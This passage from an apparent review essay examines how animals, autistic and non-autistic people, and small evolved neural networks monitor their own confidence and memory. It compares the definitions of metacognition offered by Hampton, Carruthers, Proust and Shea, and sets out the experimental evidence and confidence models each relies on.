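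Choosing early does not remove every bodily cue. Hampton recalls old experiments in which animals "remembered" which door hid food by facing it throughout the delay. Shea and Heyes raise a similar worry about Foote and Crystal's rats. The levers for "short" and "long" stayed in the same places, so a rat could take up a position during the trial and use it as a cue for accepting or declining. Shea and Heyes also point out that the hole for declining was still there on forced tests, though unlit, so the rats' attempts to use it might have lowered their scores on those tests. In Hampton's task, the remaining possibility is that the monkey noticed whether its body was alert or drowsy. That would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture triggered the alert state.

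### Which of these are internal signals?

All four mechanisms can involve an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. A tone produces an impression in the dolphin's brain, hesitation reflects a conflict between responses, and an animal is drawn more strongly to an answer it knows. All four therefore count as metacognitive monitoring under the functional definition, provided that the signal correlates with accuracy.

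The definition would even count a simple timer as metacognitive monitoring. Suppose a monkey is right 90% of the time after a short delay and 50% of the time after a long one, and half of its tests use each delay. An internal timer that registers only "short" or "long" would separate its correct answers from its errors with an AUROC2 of 0.74. Among tests with the same delay, the timer's AUROC2 would be 0.5.

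Hampton makes a different distinction, between public and private mechanisms. A private mechanism depends on privileged access, meaning information about one's own states that nobody could recover from the input alone. In his example, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You have to search your memory, and you can judge the result better than anyone else. But if a friend asks whether you, a psychologist, could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can predict your success about as well as you can. An observer with a stopwatch could match the timer's 0.74, but could not tell which of the 100-second tests Hampton's monkey would fail.

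Hampton's 2009 review explicitly includes public metacognition, although *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* says he reserves the word "metacognition" for private mechanisms. In *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, a commentary from the same year, he compares metacognition with learning and perception, which he thinks are "best defined functionally" because various mechanisms underlie them. His functional definition is stricter than Cacioli's in one respect, because it requires the animal to do something with the signal. There must be a behaviour that can be scored, variation in how well the animal performs it, and a second behaviour, such as skipping, that correlates with that performance.

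The public–private distinction does not settle the argument about Hampton's experiment either. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, accepts that the field came to treat the experiment's design as the gold standard but argues that a model without metacognition predicts the results. The model adapts the associative simulation of the rats' task, so that the animal declines once its fading memory of the picture is too weak to compete. Memory is weaker after a longer delay, even one the animal has never experienced, and absent when no picture was shown. If memory strength also varies between trials with the same delay, the animal will do better on tests it chooses than on forced ones.

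Crystal's alternative to metacognition is very close to what Hampton calls private metacognition, since in both accounts the monkey's choice depends on the strength of its own memory. Hampton asks whether competition between responses can work when the animal must choose before the test appears. The remembered picture is not on the screen yet, so the memory can't simply draw the monkey towards it. The memory has to make the monkey touch a flag that is the same whichever picture it saw, so its strength must affect the choice independently of its content. This is a real difference from the density task, whether or not it counts as metacognition.

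### Pigeons that remember but do not decline

Pigeons are a useful contrast because they can do matching tasks of this kind. In 1999 Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth reported possible signs of metacognition in pigeons, but in 2008 Jennifer Sutton and Shettleworth concluded that pigeons do not show metamemory in delayed matching. Hampton cites three pigeon studies in his review and finds no reliable evidence of metacognition in any of them. Two of the three offered the choice before the test.

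These failures are some evidence against the idea that simple learning is enough to pass, because pigeons are good at learning associations and should do well if nothing more is needed. Hampton considers this argument tempting but premature, because pigeons might fail through poor attention, weak impulse control or lack of motivation. Crystal likewise warns that failing one test does not show that a species lacks the ability, since a better-designed test may reveal it.

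The functional definition has trouble accounting for this contrast. If a pigeon usually picks the right picture when its memory is strong and guesses when it is weak, the strength of its memory separates its correct responses from its errors. If the pigeon also accepts and declines tests at random, it still counts as monitoring itself under Cacioli's wording, but not under Hampton's criteria, which require a second behaviour that varies with accuracy. If the pigeon results are right, the birds have the signal but don't use it, so a definition that omits use cannot distinguish them from Hampton's monkey.

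### A network evolved to pass the test

Researchers can inspect an artificial network's mechanism directly, whereas they must infer a monkey's from its behaviour. Yamato and colleagues gave small networks a version of Hampton's task. A network received one of five patterns, such as 00001, followed by a variable number of blanks (00000). On two-thirds of trials it could then decline the memory test for a reward of 0.3. Otherwise it had to pick out the original pattern from all five, earning 1 if right and nothing if wrong. The researchers started with 300 networks and, for 1,000 generations, copied the most successful ones with random changes.

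One of the ten runs produced a network that met the researchers' strictest standard for metamemory. With a delay of 40 and the pattern 00001, the network took 27% of the tests it was allowed to decline. It was right on 84% of those, compared with 36% of the tests it was forced to take. The researchers could also find out how it would have done on the tests it declined, which is impossible with a monkey. It would have been right on 17.5% of them, about what guessing among five patterns would give. The results were similar for the other four patterns, so the network was not just avoiding a difficult one.

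By choosing which tests to take, the monkey earned about 0.44 per trial on average, compared with 0.36 if it had taken every test and 0.30 if it had declined every test. If taking a test counts as high confidence and declining as low confidence, these figures give an AUROC2 of about 0.78.

The network stores the pattern in five connections to a single unit, called the core modulatory neuron. During the delay, signals from two other units cancel out, which keeps these connections from changing. Sometimes noise upsets this balance, and the connections drift towards large negative values, which erases the pattern. At the moment of choice, all five inputs receive the same small value, which carries no information about the pattern. The total reaching the core unit is positive if the memory is intact and negative if it has decayed. When the total is negative, the core unit changes other connections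 so that the network declines the test.

Yamato and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, a network passes the behavioural test without merely reacting to particular inputs. At the second, its choice draws on what it has stored. At the third, its choice depends on a second-order representation, a stored record of the state of the memory. They place their network at the third level because its changed connections record whether the memory is still there. They also describe a simpler network that would feed the same check straight to its outputs and could behave the same way, but would reach only the second level. Some networks from their earlier work passed such tests by declining patterns that were hard to remember, and others by detecting a disturbance in their connections without consulting the memory.

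This is strong evidence that passing Hampton's test does not reveal the mechanism. The case for a second-order representation is weaker. The changed connections carry information about the memory, but so would the simpler network's output, and briefly keeping the result before using it seems a small step towards representing a memory as a memory. The core unit also helps select the answer during the test, so the evaluation is not fully separate from the decision. The network's history also differs from that of Hampton's monkeys. For most of its evolution, 50 of every 300 trials had no pattern, and only declining them earned a reward. Its ancestors were therefore selected for declining such trials, whereas the monkeys extended their behaviour to a new kind of trial.

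If two of these networks behaved identically, their choices would give the same AUROC2, so finding out whether a network consults its own memory requires looking at its wiring.

### The evidence across species

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, published in 2025, finds the strongest evidence in rhesus macaques, and later experiments have largely made up for Hampton's tiny sample. Other macaques also declined more tests after long delays or when they had seen no picture. One monkey still declined appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, so it was not relying on cues from the task. Another set of experiments rejected six explanations other than memory monitoring.

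Macaques also use information other than the strength of a memory. Hampton (2019) reports in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* that their accuracy improves more when they can see the test while deciding whether to take it than when they must decide beforehand. The test presumably gives them further clues, such as how familiar the options look. A score based on discrimination alone would therefore favour letting them see the test, even though this provides weaker evidence of private access. Such clues can also mislead monkeys. They were more confident about high-contrast pictures than low-contrast ones, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. By the functional definition this makes their monitoring worse, but it is useful evidence that confidence and choice do not draw on exactly the same information.

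Most of the evidence about great apes comes from the tubes task. When looking took more effort, apes made fewer unnecessary looks but still looked when they had not seen the food go in. When the reward was more attractive, they made more unnecessary looks, whereas response competition predicts that they would reach for the food sooner. Apes have done less well on tests closer to Hampton's. Orangutans and gorillas could try to remember which cup hid two grapes or settle for a cup with one. When they had to choose before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. In another experiment, chimpanzees answered a memory test and then had to walk to a dispenser in time to collect any reward. Before any feedback, they set off more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

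The results for capuchins are mixed. Two capuchins declined more memory tests after longer delays, but only one was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Capuchins also looked into transparent tubes whose contents they could already see, and when looking took more effort, they looked less whether or not they knew where the food was. Guinea baboons and two other macaque species looked for information when they needed it. The only study of lemurs found no sign of metacognition. Outside the primates, Hampton considers the evidence comparatively strong for rats and weak for pigeons and dogs, although in an earlier table he left open the possibility that the rats were responding to particular noises.

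These results don't support a ranking of species. Macaques have usually had long training on computerised decline tasks, while apes have had less training and fewer trials, mostly with tubes. Capuchins also tolerate risk unusually well, so they may take a test they expect to fail.

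## Whether monitoring requires a theory of mind

A monkey that declines a hard trial may be thinking that it doesn't know the answer, or it may just expect that neither answer will bring food. Since 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that an expectation about food is enough to explain the choice. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, accept that monkeys and apes make flexible, controlled decisions, so they are not defending the associative models, but they deny that an animal has to represent its own mind to make such decisions.

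### Declining as a judgement of risk

The account starts from the idea that beliefs and desires come in degrees. An animal can be almost certain that a box is dense or only slightly inclined to think so, and it can want some outcomes more than others. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to it, an error −1 and declining 0.2. If it believes with strength p that the box is dense, answering "dense" is worth on average

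p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If the animal's belief has strength 0.55, answering is worth 0.1, less than the 0.2 it gets for declining, so it declines. If the belief has strength 0.9, answering is worth 0.8, so it answers. The animal switches from declining to answering at a strength of 0.6.

The animal's belief is about the box, its desires are about food and delays, and nothing in the calculation represents the animal's own mind. The strength of the belief is still an internal signal that predicts whether the animal will be right. If the belief is weak on half of the trials and strong on the other half, and the animal is right 55% of the time when it is weak and 90% when it is strong, belief strength has an AUROC2 of 0.72. Under the functional definition, this is monitoring.

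An animal that gives a 0.55 probability to the box being dense should, if it is consistent, give the same probability to "dense" being the right answer. But it could have a belief about the box without being able to represent its own answers or beliefs, which it must do to estimate its chance of being right. Choices that depend only on how the box looks cannot show whether the animal is estimating its own chance of being right. Better evidence would come from an animal that used information about its own reliability, for example by declining more often after learning that it misjudges boxes when tired.

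In a later version of the account, which involves no arithmetic, Carruthers proposes that a monkey mentally rehearses an action, such as pressing the "dense" key. When the judgement is difficult, the monkey expects the action to fail, which makes the action feel bad and declining feel better by comparison. Because the rehearsal takes up working memory, the proposal also explains why macaques use the decline response less well when they have a second task to do.

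Carruthers treats memory tests in much the same way. The monkey tries to recall what was on the screen, takes the test if a picture comes to mind, and otherwise declines. A person following this rule might say "I took the test if I could remember", but the rule is only about the screen. This account works well if memory is all or nothing. However, Carruthers says the monkey should take the test if the image is "sufficiently vivid", and vividness is a property of the memory, not of the picture on the screen. So a monkey that follows the rule is responding to its own state, even if it doesn't represent that state.

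Carruthers and Williams also offer a first-order explanation of why apes and monkeys look into tubes when they haven't seen where the food went. They analyse curiosity as an attitude towards a question. Someone who is curious about the new neighbours wonders who they are, and needn't think about her own ignorance. An ape could wonder where the food is, and this could be enough to make it look into the tubes.

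Capuchins provide a partial test of the claim about risk. They hardly ever declined in the density task, where a guess earned food half the time. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk than macaques. When researchers later gave capuchins a choice among six items, so that a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time, they began to decline sensibly. This undermines the idea that capuchins lack an ability that macaques have. It is weaker evidence against metacognition, because an animal that represented its own uncertainty would also have more reason to decline when guesses succeeded less often.

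Carruthers and Williams agree that uncertainty causes people to decline in these tasks, but they doubt that awareness of the uncertainty does. People say they declined because they were unsure, but these reports may not show that the tasks require self-awareness. People readily explain their own behaviour afterwards in terms of mental states, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that they are poor at identifying which thoughts and feelings made them act.

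### Knowing one's own mind by reading it

Carruthers also claims that people work out their own attitudes with the same theory of mind that they use on other people, not with a special faculty for looking inward. In his view, they have more evidence in their own case, such as their inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, call this the one-system view and compare it with two rivals. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that self-awareness comes first, through introspection, and that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose two systems, one for knowing one's own mind and one for knowing other minds.

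Macaques matter to this debate because there is no evidence that they attribute knowledge or beliefs to one another. If they represent their own uncertainty, then self-knowledge can exist without a theory of mind, which would count against the one-system view. Carruthers therefore needs a first-order explanation of why they decline trials. But such an explanation would not establish the one-system view, since monkeys could decline by judging risk even if people had a special faculty of introspection.

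Great apes are less useful for deciding between the theories. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee went for food if a dominant rival had not seen where it was. He concludes that apes understand what others see and know, although whether they understand beliefs is still controversial. An ape that represented its own knowledge would therefore fit all three views.

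Carruthers and Williams also make an evolutionary argument. People judge their own thinking rather inaccurately, and the ability develops late in childhood and varies between cultures, whereas theory of mind appears in infancy. If our monkey-like ancestors could already monitor themselves, natural selection should have made the ability fast and reliable in a species that depends so much on learning. But the argument assumes that people judge their own thinking with the same ability that monkeys use when they decline trials. Carruthers and Williams themselves deny this, and people may be very good at what the monkeys do.

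### Autism and the difference between skipping and saying

In his reply to Smith's group, Carruthers proposed testing the prediction that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still skip trials sensibly but would be less accurate in their explicit judgements of their own uncertainty. Autistic people are a natural group to study because, on average, they do worse than others on tests of theory of mind.

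Carruthers helped carry out the test, a 2019 study by Nicholson and colleagues that compared 21 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. In the task based on the animal experiments, participants saw two lines or two patches of dots and had three seconds to click on the longer line or the patch with more dots. They won 10p for a right answer and lost 10p for an error, or they could click on a red arrow to skip the trial and win or lose nothing. In the other task, there was no arrow, and participants saw the question "Are you confident?" after each answer. If they clicked "yes", they won 10p if they had been right and lost 10p if they had been wrong. Clicking "no", like skipping, left their winnings unchanged.

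The two groups were about equally accurate in both tasks, at around 70%. Both skipped trials that were harder than the ones they attempted, and the difference between the groups in how well they did this was not significant. But the autistic participants' stated confidence was less closely related to their accuracy. The researchers measured this relation with a statistic called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

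Here a is the number of confident right answers, b confident errors, c right answers without confidence and d errors without confidence. If these are 35, 10, 7 and 8, gamma is (280 − 70) / (280 + 70), or 0.6. Gamma is 0 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The autistic group's average gamma was lower by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

How well participants skipped trials was almost unrelated to how well they stated their confidence, with a correlation of 0.12. They also took two tests of theory of mind. In one, they chose words for people's mental states from photographs of their eyes, and in the other, they described the behaviour of animated triangles. Scores on these tests accounted for 14% of the variation in gamma but less than 1% in skipping.

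Carruthers predicted this pattern, but the evidence about skipping is limited. The autistic participants attempted 94% of the trials and skipped only about four each, while the others attempted 87% and skipped about eight. Neither group had much reason to skip more, because even a pure guess breaks even on average. The two tasks were also scored differently. Gamma compares right answers with wrong ones, whereas the skipping score compares the difficulty of the skipped and attempted trials, so someone who skipped whenever two lines looked nearly equal would do well on it. Scores this different might be unrelated even if both depended on the same ability.

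The next study, *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), fixed much of this. Its participants, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, judged which of two patches had more pixels or was a lighter blue. In one task they then bet by choosing between a shape that won or lost 30 points and one that won or lost 10. In the other they said whether they were confident, with 30 points at stake for "yes" and 10 for "no". The researchers could now use the same score, the ratio of meta-d' to d', for both tasks.

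The autistic group's ratio was significantly lower when they stated their confidence but not when they bet. Their average meta-d' was 0.88 for stated confidence, compared with 1.36 in the other group, and 0.91 for bets, compared with 1.03. The difference between the tasks in the size of this gap only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Across all 50 participants, the correlation between the ratios for the two tasks was almost exactly zero.

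With a chance p of being right, the large bet is worth 30(2p − 1) on average and the small one 10(2p − 1), so a participant who only wanted to maximise points would always make the large bet when p is above one half. Expected value therefore does not explain these bets. Nicholson and colleagues suggest instead that the bets depend on fluency, meaning how easily the mind processes something. An easy judgement feels good, which makes people more willing to take a risk, and a difficult one does the opposite. They add that ease of processing is different from awareness of that ease, and that only the awareness is metacognitive.

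### Keeping theory of mind busy

Autism might affect self-knowledge and theory of mind separately, so the same researchers also tried to interfere with theory of mind in people without autism. They divided 160 adults, mostly students, equally among four conditions. Participants did either the betting task or the stated-confidence task, by itself or while listening to short phrases and choosing the word, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", that best described the speaker's state of mind.

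The extra task lowered the average meta-d' for stated confidence from 1.76 to 1.13 but hardly changed it for bets (1.38 to 1.33). The ratios of meta-d' to d' showed the same pattern, with a little clearer difference between the tasks (p = 0.03).

Any distraction might make it harder to report confidence, so two further groups of 31 people did the stated-confidence task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases. The other heard the words in reverse order, spoken in a neutral voice, which left little state of mind to detect. Neither group's ratio was significantly lower than that of people who did the task alone. For the reversed phrases, the data favoured a real difference from the mindreading group by about 4 to 1, which is fairly convincing. For the original phrases, the odds were only 1.4 to 1, and the average meta-d' of 1.14 was almost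 the same as the mindreading group's 1.13. Nicholson and colleagues wondered whether people who heard the original phrases would notice the speaker's feelings automatically, which could explain the weaker result. They also accept that choosing between new emotion words on every trial may be harder than choosing between "male" and "female".

Some correlations that the one-system view predicts did not appear. In both experiments, scores on the test with photographs of eyes did not predict how well people stated their confidence. Scores on the triangles test did, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.26, but these were significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 90 people to detect correlations of this size reliably.

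The lack of correlation between betting and stated confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rahnev found that most measures of metacognition give unstable results from one day to another, and this noise makes real relationships harder to detect. If only 30% of the variation in each score were stable, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.18, which a study of 50 people would usually miss.

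Results from other studies of autism are inconsistent. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies of explicit judgements, with 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic participants. On average, autistic participants were moderately less accurate about their own performance, but the difference was small in adults. Effects ranged from a deficit of 1.43 standard deviations to an advantage of 0.96. One of those studies, *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* (Grainger, Williams and Lind, 2016), found that autistic participants were as accurate as others at judging whether they had learned pairs of words. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025) found that autistic people were worse at rotating shapes in their minds but had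 higher metacognitive efficiency on that task.

The evidence from betting is also mixed. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019) found that autistic adults bet on their answers as accurately as others, though more slowly. This fits the claim that betting doesn't require a theory of mind. But in both a student sample and a general population sample, people with more autistic traits bet less accurately, which is unexpected if the claim is true.

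The experiments make it plausible that people can skip trials and place bets without thinking about their own minds. Nicholson and colleagues accept that this doesn't show monkeys do the same, and the evidence that stated confidence depends on theory of mind in particular is modest. The experiments also show that the functional definition is ambiguous. A person's bets and statements of confidence are different signals and can have different type 2 sensitivities, so there may be no single answer to how well she monitors herself.

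### The reply from Smith's group

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) concede in *Metacognition is prior* that first-order strategies can explain some of the animal findings. But they accuse Carruthers of choosing the oldest experiments and ignoring later ones, particularly a delayed-feedback experiment in which a monkey's decisions to decline trials followed its own mistaken idea of the boundary.

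That experiment is stronger evidence against an associative-learning explanation than against Carruthers's. On his account, a monkey would have weak beliefs about boxes near where it thought the boundary was, and would see answering as risky there. The group's other main evidence was that capuchins and pigeons, which are good at first-order tasks, fail to use the decline response. Capuchins' later success on the six-item task has weakened this argument.

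Couchman and colleagues' most interesting objection concerns another part of Carruthers's 2008 account, the gatekeeping mechanism he proposed to explain what animals do when two options are almost equally attractive. If two competing plans are too close in strength, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on the stronger one and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues reply that a mechanism that assesses the outputs of first-order cognition and changes the animal's strategy is already second-order, so Carruthers has described metacognition under another name.

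Carruthers and Williams argue that a metacognitive process must be about other cognitive processes, not just above them as attention is above perception. They don't require the animal to have a concept of uncertainty. Someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without recognising it as one, and an animal might represent its own uncertainty just as unspecifically. But it would have to represent it somehow, whereas a gatekeeper could compare the strengths of two plans without representing them as anything.

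Couchman and colleagues also argue that theory of mind could not have evolved first. They ask how the first animal to read minds could have attributed "wants a cookie" to another if it had no idea what wanting was like. They find it more natural that animals first knew their own states and then extended the idea to others. Their argument assumes that an animal can only attribute states it has already noticed in itself. But an animal might have begun with a rough idea of some hidden state that makes others reach for food, because that helped it predict their behavior. Couchman and colleagues also observe that no known species has a theory of mind but lacks metacognition. This counts against Carruthers only if the animals' success on metacognition tests involves representing their own mental states, which he disputes.

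### Monitoring without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust, following Nelson and Narens, defines metacognition in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019) as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. She rejects the requirement that it represent mental states as mental states. She argues that calling metacognition second-order by definition makes "theory a matter of definition" and hampers research. In her view, experiments should determine whether monitoring involves thoughts about thoughts.

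She distinguishes two forms. Conceptual metacognition uses beliefs about oneself and the task, as when a student reasons that she is bad at dates and should revise them. Procedural metacognition uses feelings that arise from the activity itself. When people search their memory, for example, their brains register how soon an answer starts to come, how long the search lasts and how many alternatives come up. These cues concern how the search is going, whatever its subject. They produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, without people knowing how, and that feeling guides the decision to answer, keep searching or give up.

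The feelings can become more reliable through learning. The brain compares its current confidence with the level it expects from past outcomes, and the mismatch adjusts how much weight each cue receives. So in Proust's account, an animal that learned from reinforcement may still be monitoring itself, depending on whether it learned about the stimuli or about signals from its own processing.

Her main evidence comes from young children. In a 2008 study, children of about three and a half learned pairs of items and could then skip parts of a memory test. A later test of all the items showed that they were more accurate on those they had accepted than on those they had skipped. In a 2013 study, children of the same age chose an answer and rated their confidence on a row of five faces. Their ratings were no higher for items they remembered than for items they did not, but they looked longer at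 the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

If procedural monitoring doesn't depend on theory of mind, the two should also vary independently between children. In 2014, Proust and two colleagues found that three-year-olds skipped trials adaptively, and that how well they did so was unrelated to their performance on false-belief tests, in which a child must understand that someone else is mistaken. According to *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (2021), a study of German and Japanese children replicated this, but other studies have linked children's metacognition to their theory of mind. Explicit confidence ratings may be more closely related to theory of mind. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) notes that children become able to use them at four or five, around when they start to pass theory-of-mind tests,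 but describes this as indirect evidence that the two share resources.

Proust and Carruthers both find, in different groups of people, that skipping and betting can work well when explicit judgements about oneself do not. Proust takes this to mean that metacognition has a procedural form, whereas Carruthers concludes that skipping and betting are not metacognitive. Their explanations of the behaviour have also grown very similar. Nicholson, Carruthers and their colleagues explain the bets by fluency, which is one of Proust's main examples of a metacognitive cue. In discussing Carruthers's interpretation of two studies of children, Proust writes that she and Carruthers disagree about how to define "metacognition", not about the underlying theory.

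### Representing a property of one's own processing

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, take a position between the functional definition and Carruthers's view. They define metacognition as control that uses a representation of "a property of a cognitive process". An animal doesn't need a theory of mind or any self-awareness to do this.

Shea and colleagues give the example of a group of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to the length of a line. The average firing rate represents the length, and the spread of the firing rates indicates how reliable that estimate is. Suppose three neurons indicate lengths of 9, 10 and 11 centimetres on one occasion and 4, 10 and 16 on another. The average is 10 both times, but the second estimate is less reliable. If the brain uses the spread to set how much influence the estimate has, Shea and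 colleagues count the spread as a metacognitive representation.

This definition is stricter than the functional one in two ways. The brain must use the signal, so a spread that predicted errors but went unused would not qualify. The signal must also concern the processing and not only the world, so control that relies only on what things are worth, or on the animal's goals, does not count. But the definition does not require separate evaluation, since Shea and colleagues allow that a metacognitive representation may use exactly the same information as the decision.

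They think that many species have metacognition of this kind, which can work automatically and may need only simple reinforcement learning. They also describe a second kind, probably unique to humans, that makes such information available for people to report. They suggest that its purpose is to let people coordinate. For example, one hunter can tell another that he has a good view of the rabbit, so that both can rely on the better view. This differs from theory of mind because the hunter is reporting on his own perception, not working out what someone else has seen.

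It is hard to tell when a signal represents reliability and when it only varies with reliability. In the three-neuron example, the spread and the estimate are separate quantities, and the spread affects how much the estimate counts, so it is natural to say that the spread is about the estimate. Belief strength is harder to classify. A strength of 0.55 might represent how likely the box is to be dense or how much the animal can trust its perception of the box, and the animal would make the same decision either way.

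### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on how a monkey declines. Suppose that a monkey declines because it believes with a strength of only 0.55 that a box is dense, that its beliefs are stronger when it is right, and that no other process is involved. The various definitions would classify this case as follows:

| Position | What it requires | Does the monkey qualify? |
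|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | An internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones | Yes |
| Shea and colleagues | Control that uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process | Only if belief strength represents how reliable the monkey's perception is |
| Proust | Control and monitoring of one's own cognitive activity, with or without concepts | Only if the monkey is responding to how its processing is going |
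| Carruthers and Williams | A process that is about one's own cognition | No |

The philosopher Gary Comstock would exclude the monkey for another reason. In *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (2019), he holds that metacognition is conscious by definition, because one cannot think about one's own thoughts without being conscious of them. He would rather call "implicit metacognition" simply cognition, though he suspects the choice of term is only verbal. Proust's complaint about stipulation applies here too. If metacognition has to be conscious, showing that an animal has it requires first showing that the animal is conscious of its thoughts, which is much harder to test than whether it can tell its right answers from its errors.

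Carruthers can defend his definition as the established one in research on people, where psychologists describe metacognition as thinking about thinking. That usage supports requiring a representation of one's own cognition, but not a theory of mind. The claim that people use their theory of mind to form such representations is a separate, empirical one, and it could be false even if his definition is right.

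Another factual question in the dispute is whether people's explicit confidence draws on the signals that guide their bets and skips. Larger studies could test this by using the same score for both, with enough trials for stable results. A further question is whether animals respond only to what they believe about the world or also to how their own processing is going. The macaques' misplaced confidence about high-contrast pictures suggests that ease of processing affects their choices, as Proust's account predicts. An experimenter could test this by changing how easily an animal processes a stimulus while keeping the evidence for each answer the same. If the animal then declined more or fewer trials, the strength of its belief about the stimulus would not fully explain its choices. A high AUROC2 cannot settle this question, because belief strength and ease of processing can both separate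 right answers from wrong ones.

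## Rat neurons and two models of how confidence is computed

Researchers can look for a confidence signal directly by recording from an animal's neurons, instead of inferring one from declined trials. In 2008 Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and two colleagues did this with rats. A rat put its nose into a port, smelled a mixture of two odours, and went left or right for water depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures were easy to classify when one odour was much stronger and hard when the two were nearly equal.

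The researchers recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. Many of these neurons fired at different rates after right and wrong choices about the same mixture, even before the rat learned whether it would get water. A signal that tracked only the mixture's difficulty would not have differed between right and wrong choices. In another version of the task, the water came after a delay, and the rat could give up and start a new trial. Rats were willing to wait longer when they were more likely to have chosen correctly.

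These neurons clearly meet the functional definition. Their relevance to metacognition is less clear, because the researchers could explain the firing with a simple model of the decision itself. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate* (2008), Kepecs calls confidence estimation "a core component of the process of decision-making" that animals in general probably share.

### Confidence as distance from the boundary

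The simple model is a first-order account. Let s be the true strength of the stimulus, positive if odour A is stronger and negative if odour B is. The rat's evidence, x, equals s plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The rat chooses A if x is above 0 and B if it is below. If the rat starts out treating all values of s as equally likely, then after smelling the mixture it should believe that s lies somewhere around x, with the same spread σ. The probability that s is on the same side of the boundary as x is therefore

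C = Φ(|x| / σ)

where Φ is again the proportion of the standard normal curve below a given value. This is the confidence the rat should have in its choice. It is 0.5 when the evidence is exactly on the boundary, 0.84 when it is one standard deviation away and 0.98 when it is two away.

A different assumption gives a curve of much the same shape. Suppose there are only two possible stimuli, at +μ and −μ, and they are equally likely. The evidence x is then e^(2μx/σ²) times as probable under the first as under the second, so by Bayes' rule

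C = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ|x|/σ²))

This is a logistic curve, and it too starts at 0.5 and rises with the distance of x from the boundary.

The model makes a surprising prediction about errors. As the stimulus gets stronger, average confidence should rise on correct trials but fall on wrong ones. The first formula, with σ set to 1, gives these averages:

| Stimulus strength | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
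|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.93 | 0.64 |

On an easy trial, the evidence starts far from the boundary, so noise that causes an error rarely pushes it much past the boundary, and confidence tends to be low. On a hard trial, the evidence starts near the boundary, so noise can easily carry it far to the wrong side, where confidence is higher. The rat can show this pattern without noticing that it has made a mistake. It doesn't know s, which is why its confidence averages 0.75 on trials where it can only guess.

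This single signal has an AUROC2 of 0.80 at a strength of 1, so a rat's neurons could respond differently to right and wrong choices about the same mixture without a second system.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) tested the model more closely by measuring how long ten rats would wait for water. After a correct choice, the water usually arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds. After an error it never came, and the rat got no signal that it had been wrong. On a few correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to see how long the rat would wait.

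A rat that has waited for some time without getting water has more and more reason to think it made a mistake. It should leave once it could expect water sooner by starting again. With exponentially distributed delays, the best waiting time is

T = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

where τ is the time constant of the delays, 1.5 seconds in this experiment, and κ is the average rate of reward in the session. If a rat typically gets water every 15 seconds, κτ is 0.1. It should then wait 6.6 seconds when its confidence is 0.9 but only 3.9 seconds when its confidence is 0.6.

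The rats' behaviour matched the model closely. After correct choices, they waited longer when the mixture was easy than when it was hard, and after errors they waited longer when it was hard. The time they spent sniffing hardly varied with the mixture, so they are unlikely to have used it as a cue. Waiting time is better evidence than a decline response because it gives experimenters a graded measure of confidence on the same trial as a choice. Lak and colleagues also point out that an animal may decline a trial because its attention or motivation has lapsed.

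Recent work on people also suggests that confidence follows the quality of the sensory evidence. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025) describes models of hearing that estimate a sound's location or pitch and how uncertain that estimate is. People's bets closely followed the models' uncertainty. Much of that agreement could come from differences between easy and hard sounds, though, so it is weaker evidence about how people distinguish right from wrong answers about the same sound.

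### A second sample of evidence

People often realise that they have pressed the wrong button almost as soon as they press it. The first-order model cannot explain this, because in that model the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. The observer always chooses the option that the evidence favours, so her confidence in it can't fall below one half.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose a second-order model to explain both confidence and error detection. The model uses two correlated but not identical samples of evidence about the same stimulus. The first, x_act, determines the choice. The observer then evaluates that choice by combining the second, x_conf, with her knowledge of what she chose.

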